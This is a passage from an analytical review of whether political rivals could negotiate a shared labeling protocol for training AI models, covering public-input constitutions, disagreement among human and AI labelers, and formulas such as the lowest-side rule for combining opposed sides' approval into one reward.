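A constitution can also contain principles that conflict. One of the public's principles favors the response that acknowledges more than one correct answer, while another favors the response that sticks to facts over opinion. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. Political rivals would find it hard to do the same, because they would expect many of their disputes to depend on how these conflicts are resolved.

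### Separating goals from predictions

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, object to constitutions with principles as vague as "the most good qualities". Applying such a principle requires a value judgment, so the public loses part of its say to the person or AI doing the grading. Konya and colleagues think that having the public vote on precise rules instead would mix up two kinds of disagreement. People may oppose a rule because they don't share its goal, or because they expect it to backfire.

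Their analysis treats a person's approval of an action as approximately

approval = Σ (value of goal j × expected change in the chance of achieving goal j)

where the sum runs over all the goals. The value of each goal comes from what the person wants. The expected change is a prediction, and the person could be wrong about it.

Suppose a chatbot could remind users to bring photo ID whenever they ask where to vote. Two people both want users to cast a ballot that counts, and each gives this goal a value of 1. One expects the reminder to raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, because fewer users will arrive without ID. The other expects it to lower the chance by 5 points, because some users who have no ID will stay home. Their approval of the reminder is therefore +0.05 and −0.05, and they vote on opposite sides when deciding whether to include it. If both accepted the same expert's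 prediction, they would vote the same way.

Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public about goals and left the rules to experts. They tried this in three areas of mental health: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations.

First, about 300 members of the public discussed what good and bad outcomes a chatbot might cause and what values it should respect. They submitted more than 1,000 statements. Only about ten people voted on each one, so an algorithm predicted how everyone else would have voted. The researchers then estimated each statement's support in many segments of the population, including political parties, and ranked the statements by their support in whichever segment supported them least. GPT-4 turned the statements with more than roughly 50% support in that segment into a draft list of goals, and about seven mental health experts improved the wording.

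In the second round, about 300 people voted on the goals, both individually and as a set. Each set had between 96% and 98% support overall, and between 92% and 96% in the least supportive segment. The researchers then kept the individual goals that had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment.

The first filter could explain some of the 96% to 98%, because it kept divisive statements from reaching GPT-4. The researchers applied the final filter after people had voted on the sets, so it can't have affected those figures. The subject must have helped too, since neither party has a reason to oppose goals like the user understanding an issue or diagnosis better, or avoiding impulsive actions. The sample also had a much better opinion of AI than the public does. In the sample, 19% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a 2023 Pew survey.

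The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each area. The rules were much more specific than the goals. For example, one barred the chatbot from promising that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom. Experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each goal. A rule's weight was the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over all the goals.

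GPT-4o then graded answers on each applicable rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it, and the weighted average was the reward. An answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 gets (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.5. To check these rewards, mental health experts rated 65 answers by how well they served the goals. The correlation between the rewards and the ratings was 0.841, which is a good result for a small test. Giving all the rules equal weight reduced it only to 0.833. The researchers didn't train a model on the reward.

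Rules that the experts personally supported more were, if anything, slightly less useful for predicting their ratings of the answers (an average correlation of −0.17). Their judgments of whether a rule would advance the goals predicted its usefulness somewhat better (0.23). Both correlations are weak, but negotiators could ask whether a proposed rule serves a goal they have already accepted, instead of whether they like the rule.

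An earlier project by some of the same researchers asked the public to approve an actual chatbot policy on mental health, which got 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating goals from predictions explains the improvement. This is plausible, but comparing two separate projects can't confirm it.

The method would be harder to apply to voter ID. Nearly everyone would support the goals "Eligible citizens can vote" and "Nobody votes illegally", but the two sides would disagree about how much weight each should get. The participants in the mental health project ranked their goals, but the reward gave every goal equal weight. Suppose experts rate a rule at +0.6 for helping eligible citizens vote and −0.2 for preventing illegal votes. With equal weights, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/2, or 0.2. If preventing illegal votes counts four times as much, the score is (0.6 − 4 × 0.2)/5, or −0.04,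 and the rule is rated harmful instead of useful.

Rivals would also have to accept the experts' predictions. They would more easily accept a psychologist's prediction of how a distressed user will react than a political scientist's prediction of the effect of an ID law. The seed companies on Kauai rejected the panel's conclusions even though their managers were on it.

### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

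OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, judged finished answers instead of goals or principles. For each of at least five prompts on sensitive subjects, participants ranked four answers and explained their choices. To compare their preferences with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

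The participants and the ranking model agreed about 80% of the time. This probably overstates support for the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, and the model may have relied on that training where the Spec was unclear.

Participants' rankings closely matched the Spec on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They differed from it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These differences don't show that participants disagreed with one another, but they do suggest that support for a general principle, such as objectivity, may not carry over to specific rules, such as those on political content.

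OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes one adopted change. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. OpenAI clarified that this permission covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, politician or party. The October 2025 version of the Spec includes this wording (OpenAI, 2025). Under it, a model may write a speech explaining why Candidate X is the best choice, but not a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

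Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow more political content tailored to individuals. According to OwnYourAI, the company declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It also postponed allowing erotica for adults, which a large share of participants supported. OpenAI had good reason to be careful about political targeting, since participants had judged one conversation at a time and nothing had prompted them to think about millions of personalized messages. Still, the public could only advise OpenAI, whereas a signatory to a negotiated protocol could have withheld its consent.

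In the study, OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements, which a protocol would have to deal with, for future research. It didn't go back to ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

A successor study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to those disputes by collecting contested prompts together with rubrics based on the values behind people's preferences. Scores from these rubrics predicted human rankings that the researchers had held back, and revealed differences in behavior among models in the GPT-5 family. *CoVal* is a prototype, but its dataset is public, and others can use it to study why people preferred an answer. Before negotiating, political rivals could have each side's labelers write a rubric for the same voter ID answers. The negotiators could then see which criteria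 they already shared and concentrate on the others.

### Agreement on divisive subjects

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes an experiment that deliberately included divisive subjects. A representative sample of 500 Americans considered three contentious prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. Participants contributed values that a chatbot could draw on in each situation and judged which values were wiser. The researchers compiled these judgments into what they call a moral graph. OpenAI funded the work, according to Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial.

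About 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if other participants hadn't voted their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people experts.

People can apparently accept a shared result on a subject as divisive as abortion, but in this case they were considering how a chatbot should treat a woman who needs advice. People who disagree about abortion law might still agree that the chatbot should listen and not frighten her. They might agree much less about which facts it should mention.

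An overall figure of 89% can also hide a dissatisfied minority. If 11% of Americans considered a voter ID protocol unfair, and all of them were among the at most 17% who oppose photo ID, nearly two thirds of those opponents would reject it. The approval of the least satisfied side is a more useful measure of a negotiated protocol, as in the study by Konya and colleagues.

Across these experiments, people seem to agree mostly on how a chatbot should treat users and evidence. They want it to be honest, balanced and respectful. This is encouraging for value questions, because labelers under the draft protocol judge only whether an answer fairly includes their side's perspective, and they can agree on that without agreeing about voter ID. It is less helpful for factual questions, where the rivals need to agree on something as specific as a list of studies. None of the experiments involved asking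 the public for rules that detailed on a partisan subject.

People can still reach agreement when the wording becomes more precise. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach "real consensus", especially when they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and people from many departments approve the final text. This experience is useful, but the staff share an employer and have a document to finish. An advocacy group might be less willing to sign if it learned exactly what it was giving up.

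### Individuals and organized groups

Members of the public took part in these studies as individuals, by answering questions, writing statements or joining a guided discussion. None of them bargained for an organization. A Republican who voted for "balanced information" did not commit other Republicans to anything and did not have to defend the vote to donors or a board. Participants also could not block the outcome. Anthropic could train a model on the final constitution even if a participant disliked it.

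For this reason, the experiments are weaker evidence on the first premise than the environmental cases, even though they are about AI. People did vote on Anthropic's public constitution before the model existed, as a negotiated protocol would require. But a survey participant has little reason to work out which side a principle will favor, while an organization with staff and a language model would simulate that before agreeing.

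Organizations could also trade concessions, which participants voting on separate statements couldn't do. In the vote on the public constitution, the statements about protecting offensive speech and giving priority to marginalized communities both failed to produce a principle. Two organizations that each cared deeply about one of these statements could have accepted both as a package, with wording to settle the conflicts between them. Bargaining might therefore bring back some of the subjects that voting removed. It could also endanger rules that would otherwise be easy to agree on, because an organization that knows its rival badly wants a rule on balanced information has a reason to withhold its consent until it gets something in return.

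## Whether an agreed rule settles the label

Suppose two organizations trade concessions and sign a protocol. Their labelers then have to apply it to thousands of answers that the negotiators never discussed. The second premise is that the protocol's text will settle most of those labels. If it doesn't, the agreement has resolved little, and the labelers will continue the argument.

### Two kinds of labeling

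*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labeling. Descriptive labeling records what each labeler personally thinks, like a survey, so differences between labels may reflect real differences in belief. In prescriptive labeling, labelers are asked to set their own views aside and apply a written standard, so if their labels differ, either somebody misapplied the standard or the standard is unclear.

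The draft voter ID protocol needs prescriptive labels for factual questions, because whether an answer correctly reports the listed studies shouldn't depend on what the labeler thinks of ID laws. For value questions, the protocol is meant to collect the labelers' own views. A written standard would replace the opponents' judgment of whether an answer represents them with the negotiators' guess.

Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions, and any two members agreed on 74% of the posts on average. The second group applied detailed guidelines and reached 94%. The researchers told the third group to apply the criteria for hate speech but gave it only a short definition, and its members agreed on 73%, about the same as the first group. Telling people to follow a standard apparently does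 little to increase agreement unless the standard is detailed.

This difference would matter a lot under rule 6 of the draft protocol, which lets a factual label stand if at least eight of the ten labelers on each side choose it. Suppose that labelers make mistakes independently of one another. If pairs agree 94% of the time, each labeler is right about 97% of the time, and rule 6 settles more than 99% of the labels. If pairs agree 73% of the time, each labeler is right about 84% of the time, and rule 6 settles only 63%. (Real mistakes would cluster on the hard answers, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

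Value questions require more labelers, though the labelers don't have to agree. If 60% of opponents of ID laws would approve an answer, a random sample of ten could easily show anything from 40% to 80%. In the earlier example, the model learned to drop a sentence because of the difference between 0.6 and 0.7, which is one labeler in ten. Röttger and colleagues think a representative picture of people's beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of labelers per item.

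### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a supporter and an opponent of ID laws label the same 100 answers, and each marks 80 as following rule 5 and 20 as breaking it. They agree on 80 answers, with both marking 70 as following the rule and 10 as breaking it. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is low because only 10 of the 20 answers that each labeler marked as breaking the rule were also marked that way by the other.

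Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this idea to larger groups and have roughly the same interpretation. In the hate speech experiment, Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 for the detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

Labelers often disagree about political material. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in the UK judged whether arguments from the BBC debate program *Question Time* were political at all. Three people labeled each of 1,000 arguments. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.305, and all three labelers agreed on 48.5% of the arguments. The researchers had deliberately included 200 arguments that were ambiguous to language models, but leaving these out raised alpha only to 0.317.

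Comparisons worked better, at least in aggregate. Other participants compared pairs drawn from 100 clearly political arguments, with some choosing the more left-wing argument and others the more right-wing one. The two rankings agreed at 0.889. But each ranking pooled about 2,800 judgments, and the three people who answered the same question about a pair were unanimous on only 28% of the pairs in one version and 23% in the other. A factual label under the draft protocol judges a single answer, so the unanimity figures are more relevant than the figure for the rankings.

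### Labelers' politics

Studies of toxic language provided early evidence that disagreement among labelers isn't random. This makes it a bigger problem, because random errors would partly cancel. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black labelers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate social media comments as toxic.

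More recent work finds similar effects for politics. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points to studies in which partisans labeled identical images differently. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) used images from the United States and text from the Netherlands, and found that labelers' gender and political identity were associated with significantly different labels on a range of tasks. *Whose truth is it anyway* (2025) describes a preregistered Dutch experiment and its American replication, which found that labelers' ideology or knowledge can interfere with how they judge political stances. This last result is the most worrying for a factual rule, because identifying a text's position ought to depend on reading rather than taste.

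The effect doesn't appear on every question. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labeled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their politics significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, which the study treats as a subjective judgment. The study found no systematic effect on their answers to the more factual question of whether the commenter was vaccinated.

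Oddly, the labelers agreed less on the factual question (Fleiss' kappa of 0.43) than on the subject (0.51). They found it harder to tell who was vaccinated, but their difficulties didn't follow party lines. Negotiators therefore can't tell from overall agreement whether a rule divides the two sides or confuses everybody. They would need to compare agreement within each side with agreement between the sides.

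The wording of a rule can also invite partisan readings. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 Americans sorted posts about the 2024 election into categories such as conspiracy and speculation. The definition of speculation included circulating unverified claims for political advantage, "driven by partisan interests". To apply it, a labeler has to guess the motives of a stranger who may belong to the other party. Wang and colleagues report that ideology and party affiliation shaped the labels, although a sample of 34 is too small to show much about how.

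Labelers' politics can carry over into the finished model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes training two copies of the same model with the same questions and candidate answers, changing only the political mix of the feedback. The copies then gave politically different answers to survey questions they hadn't seen in training. The researchers chose a strong contrast, so ordinary differences between labelers would presumably have a smaller effect.

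### One specification, several verdicts

AI graders can disagree about how to apply the same rules, although they belong to no party and rivals might hope they would be more consistent than people. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three graders the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 answers complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The questions were written to force a choice between two values, so the graders would probably agree more on ordinary conversations, but political questions often force such choices too.

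In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. One grader, o3, passed the answer, partly because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it for leaving out two well-established theories. The same dispute could come up over voter ID, because Rule 5 requires answers to report what the listed studies found but doesn't specify whether a one-sentence answer has to cover all of them.

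*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of rules one at a time. Five language models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Requiring all five models to agree is a demanding standard, and some of the rules were also very vague, such as one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

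He and colleagues then had a language model reword five disputed rules. One originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only prohibited promoting or condoning them, and disagreement fell by about 90% on the study's measure. Most of the people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. But a neutral history of torture arguably breaks the first rule and clearly complies with the second, a difference that a political negotiator would notice immediately.

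Graders can also agree on the wrong reading of a rule. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the parts of a rubric on which AI judges differed made the judges agree more with one another but no more with human labelers. Two organizations could therefore end up with a consistent grader that applies their rule in a way neither intended.

Even a clear set of rules can produce different labels depending on how the rules are applied together. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the same list of principles to choose between answers. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked a winner. In the other, it judged each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same answer 73% of the time, which rose to 78% with better-written principles. *Aligning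 Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) also reports that models' verdicts on a full set of rules can be inconsistent with their verdicts on the individual rules. A protocol would have to specify both the grading model and the method. Otherwise, the developer would make a choice that could change about a quarter of the labels.

Better graders would solve only part of the problem. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a rubric with four criteria and two answers that each meet a different two. If the criteria met by the first answer have weights of 0.35 each and those met by the second have weights of 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result. Without weights, the rubric doesn't determine a winner, however carefully a grader reads it.

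In the main test, the researchers gave six language models, running without step-by-step reasoning, exact results on five criteria and told them not to pick a winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of these cases. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, that answer had won on more criteria, although the instructions prohibited majority voting. Models with reasoning switched on made only 2 such mistakes in 9,720 judgments. But when GPT-6.1-sol had to read the answers itself and was not told how to weigh the criteria, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

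A negotiator could exploit the habit of counting criteria. An organization that got its main concern written as three separate criteria would beat a rival whose main concern appeared only once. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the related worry that forcing the model to decide borderline cases leaves the value judgment to the model, while the verdict appears to follow directly from the rubric.

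People do this too, even without a political stake. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looks at how Thai bar exam essays are graded. On one set of contested answers, one examiner was consistently strict, two were consistently generous, and three AI judges were consistently in between. In the case studied most closely, the examiners and the AI judges all recognized which citation the candidate had left out. They disagreed about how much to deduct for the omission because the regulations set no deduction.

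### Vague rules and precise rules

Negotiators may leave gaps like this on purpose. He and colleagues observe that ambiguous drafting can help legislators reach consensus, because each can support a statute while expecting their own reading to prevail. A vague labeling rule could likewise win signatures and leave the dispute to the adjudicators, whereas a precise one might deter whichever organization expected to lose under it.

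*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vagueness attracts support. The paper measures a proposal's ambiguity by how much simulated readers disagree about what the proposal would permit in particular cases. In four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, ambiguous proposals were no better than clearer ones at winning support from both main opinion groups. In a separate British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or be neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed.

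This weakens the case for using vagueness to win over the public, but it is weaker evidence about negotiators. An advocacy group with good lawyers might plan to fight later over what a proposal means, while someone voting on a website has no such plan. Dong and colleagues accept that ambiguity may sometimes help elites bargain. Their evidence is also correlational, and in the one domain where they checked the simulated readers against real people, the two measures of ambiguity correlated at only 0.48.

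Under the voter ID protocol, a label can depend on how raters read a single word. Suppose a chatbot answers, "Voter ID laws can lower turnout." Opponents of ID laws would say this follows rule 5, because GAO found a decrease in Kansas and Tennessee and "can" means only that it has happened somewhere. Supporters would say the sentence extends a finding about two states to ID laws in general, which rule 5 forbids. Both readings are reasonable, so all ten opponents could pass the answer and all ten supporters could fail it without anyone being careless or dishonest.

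The negotiators could prevent this by defining "can". They could allow it if at least one listed study found the effect, or only if most did. Four of the ten earlier studies that GAO reviewed found a decrease in turnout. If those ten studies made up the list, the opponents would win under the first definition and lose under the second, and both organizations could easily work this out.

A third option might save the agreement here. The rule could prohibit the word "can" and require the answer to state how many studies found a decrease, an increase and no significant effect. The sides might then argue about which number comes first, but the protocol could randomize the order. The answer would be a bit dull, but both organizations could probably accept it. So a precise rule doesn't always favor one side. Such a compromise is much harder to find on whether a large, careful study should count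 for more than a small one, because a simple count already gives them equal weight.

Most factual labels would probably be easy. An answer that gives the wrong figure for Kansas breaks rule 5 whoever reads it. Detailed guidelines produced 94% agreement even on hate speech, although those labelers weren't political rivals. So the second premise is plausible if it means most labels by number. The remaining labels would be the ones the rivals care about most, such as those on whether the chatbot may say "can".

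### Precedents, panels and pilot rounds

One remedy is to attach sample answers with agreed verdicts to the protocol, so that labelers can reason from them as judges reason from earlier cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges and describes how a rule's meaning becomes clearer as courts apply it to varied cases. But he notes that several rules may fit the same precedents, so a judge then has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Caputo's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many disputes precedents would prevent. He and colleagues tested a related idea, telling AI judges how to interpret a rule, for instance broadly or narrowly. This generally reduced disagreement, though on some rules only a few of the instructions helped.

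Precedents also have a political advantage, because they apply to both sides. Suppose the adjudicators allow "can" because one listed study is enough. The chatbot could then say that ID laws can make people more confident in elections, if any listed study found that. The ruling that helped opponents of ID laws on turnout would then hurt them on confidence. An organization that can't foresee all the uses of a precedent has more reason to ask whether the precedent is fair.

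Mixed panels could discuss the labels that the precedents don't settle. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, which found that extra context helped when individual labelers were unsure, and deliberation helped when people with different perspectives disagreed. Using the same remedy for both problems tended to reduce one and make the other worse.

The draft protocol could use the votes to tell these problems apart. If both sides split six to four, the answer or the rule is probably unclear, and the labelers need better guidance. If all ten supporters vote one way and all ten opponents vote the other, the label should go to a panel. But a panel with equal numbers from each side can deadlock, and a panel with an odd number gives one side a majority. A neutral chair could break ties, but the organizations would then fight over who the chair should be. They should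 at least have that fight before the freeze, when neither knows which cases the chair will decide.

Pilot rounds would let the organizations find unclear rules before they sign. Forum AI, a company that evaluates how AI models handle politics, describes a similar procedure in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*. It interviews experts about what makes a good answer and turns their reasoning into criteria. The experts apply the criteria to real answers, and the company revises the criteria until they produce judgments that the experts "recognize as capturing what they would have concluded on their own". It calibrates AI judges to match the experts only after these revisions. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and to the company's leadership.

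This sounds sensible, but it is a company's description of its own product and includes no agreement figures. Andrew Hall, who conducted some of the surveys of perceived slant, is an adviser to the company, according to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. An organization that didn't trust the company also wouldn't accept sending hard cases to the company's leadership.

A more basic problem is that Forum AI's experts revise the criteria after seeing the verdicts. This works for experts who want the criteria to express their own judgment. But rivals who did the same would see which wording helped them, and the pilot would become a negotiation over results. The organizations would still sign the rule before the official labeling, but their signatures would no longer show that they had accepted it without knowing whom it favored.

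The organizations could limit the damage by having a neutral statistician run the pilot and report only how often labelers disagreed about each clause, without revealing the verdicts. Measures of clarity seem to have some value in predicting disputes. Dong and colleagues cite work by Hall and Elliot Paschal in which a language model scored how clearly contracts were written for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, the scores would correctly identify the disputed one about 75% of the time.

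The pilot could also use invented studies of an invented law, with a coin toss deciding the direction of each result. Labelers could then find out whether they all understood "can" the same way, without either organization learning much about who would win on turnout. But the organizations would know the real studies, so they could apply the tested wording to the real list before signing.

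## Combining the labels of opposed sides into one reward

Labelers who read a rule the same way will still disagree on value questions, because the draft protocol asks them to speak for their own side. But reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. The third premise is that some formula can produce that number without letting either side dominate.

### Four formulas

The simplest formula is a plain average, with one vote per labeler. Ordinary reward models approximate this, since training fits their scores to the share of labelers who chose each answer. The approximation is least accurate where people disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a popular reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, such as the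 capital of France, but only 0.57 for prompts with several, such as the best season of the year. Better training could narrow this difference, but even a perfect average would let the larger side win.

For value questions, the draft protocol uses the lowest-side rule, which scores an answer by its approval on the side that likes it less. The score rises only if that side's approval rises.

Maximum equal approval picks an answer in two steps. Call the two sides' approval of an answer s₁ and s₂. The first step discards an answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Stray and colleagues show that the frontier contains exactly one point where s₁ = s₂ if approval varies smoothly from answer to answer and each side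 likes some answers more than the other side does. The lowest-side rule would pick the same point.

When there are only a few answers, the two rules can pick different ones. Suppose one answer gets 0.80 from supporters and 0.65 from opponents, and another gets 0.64 and 0.66. Both are on the frontier. Maximum equal approval picks the second because its gap is smaller, even though supporters rate it 0.16 lower than the first and opponents rate it only 0.01 higher. The lowest-side rule picks the first because its lower score is 0.65, while the second's is 0.64. The lowest-side rule is also easier to use in training because it scores each answer separately, whereas maximum equal approval picks a winner from a set.

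The last formula comes from Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate short corrections to posts. A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and iᵤ is how much more or less generous this rater is. The product fᵤ × fₙ measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's quality, and only this term counts toward publication. Raters don't have to declare a side, because the algorithm infers their viewpoints from past ratings.

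In a simplified case, 90 supporters of ID laws have viewpoint +1, ten opponents have viewpoint −1, all are equally generous, and μ is 0.5. Supporters rate a note 0.9 on average and opponents rate it 0.3, so its plain average is 0.84. Solving 0.5 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9 and 0.5 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.3 gives a viewpoint term fₙ of 0.3 and a quality iₙ of only 0.1. A note that both sides rate at 0.7 has a quality of 0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower plain average.

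In this simplified version, quality depends on the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, regardless of how many raters each side has. High ratings from one side can make up for low ratings from the other. A note rated 0.95 by one side and 0.55 by the other would score higher than the note rated 0.7 by both, which couldn't happen under the lowest-side rule. The real algorithm also penalizes large values in a way that attributes as much of the ratings as possible to viewpoint, so a note needs broad appeal to score well.

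### The PARETO study

In May 2026 Stray and colleagues published the largest test of maximum equal approval so far, with a dataset called PARETO. They took ten questions, mostly from Reddit, on each of 20 issues. All the issues were value questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. They collected eight answers to each question, each limited to 150 words. Five were the default answers of current models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, which were an argument for each side and a balanced answer that gave both arguments equal space and took no position.

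The 7,434 American participants each read four answers and rated their agreement with seven statements about each, giving 208,152 ratings in total. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral response as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. The table gives averages over the 20 issues. Its last column shows how often each answer came closest to maximum equal approval.

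| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower side on each issue, averaged | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 15% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0% |
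| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0% |

Which answer gets the highest reward depends on the formula. If a share p of the raters are liberals, the plain average is 0.60 + 0.12p for GPT's default answer and 0.68 + 0.01p for the balanced one. The default beats the balanced answer when liberals make up more than about 73% of the raters, and the liberal argument beats both above 81%. The conservative argument wins when conservatives make up more than about 78%. Under the lowest-side rule, the balanced answer beats the default by an average of 0.67 to 0.60, whatever the mix of raters.

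Real groups can be this lopsided. In Pew's survey, 83% of Americans favored requiring photo ID to vote. If approval on voter ID followed the averages in the table, a one-sided argument for photo ID would get the highest reward under a plain average over a representative sample.

Grok's default answer shows why equal averages aren't enough. Its two averages are only 0.01 apart, the same gap as the balanced answer, but both are lower, and Grok reached the frontier on only 5% of the issues. It also leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. These leans cancel out in the averages, but someone who asks about abortion still gets a liberal-leaning answer.

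The results are encouraging for the third premise. Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and on school vouchers and hate speech the best answers reached 0.70. But scores rarely rose above 0.70 on either side. If every participant had merely agreed with the statement, the score would have been 0.75, so even the best answers got fairly lukewarm approval.

On some issues, balance also reduced a group's approval by much more than the average. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of an argument for their own side, and the drop among liberals on cutting police funding was 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side, since both sides got a paragraph of the same length. This is plausible, but equal length doesn't guarantee equally good arguments.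 Either way, an anti-abortion group would find a balanced answer much harder to defend to its members than the overall figures suggest.

Participants' comments give some evidence on whether balance makes answers empty. Among people who liked a default answer, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned position and 10% for its evidence, compared with 9% and 3% among people who liked a balanced answer. Among people who disliked a balanced answer, 20% called it unclear, compared with 10% for default answers. The balanced answers were still more popular overall, so a formula that rewarded approval would probably produce more of them, even if they left out evidence that some readers valued.

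Rivals who found the plain average too crude and the lowest-side rule too strict could set a minimum score for each side, then choose the answer with the highest average among those that meet it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives rules that maximize total benefit while limiting the harm to any individual or group. The rivals would still have to negotiate the minimum, which could decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of raters are liberals. With a minimum of 0.60, GPT's default answer just qualifies and wins on the average, by 0.696 to 0.688. With a minimum of 0.65, only the balanced answer qualifies.

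### Training on predicted approval

Asking people to rate every answer during training would be too slow, so a developer would need a model that predicts their approval. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, a system Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 that helped groups write a joint statement on a political question. Participants first wrote their opinions. A language model then drafted candidate statements, a reward model predicted how strongly participants would endorse them, and the system looked for a statement with broad support. Participants criticized the result, and the system revised it.

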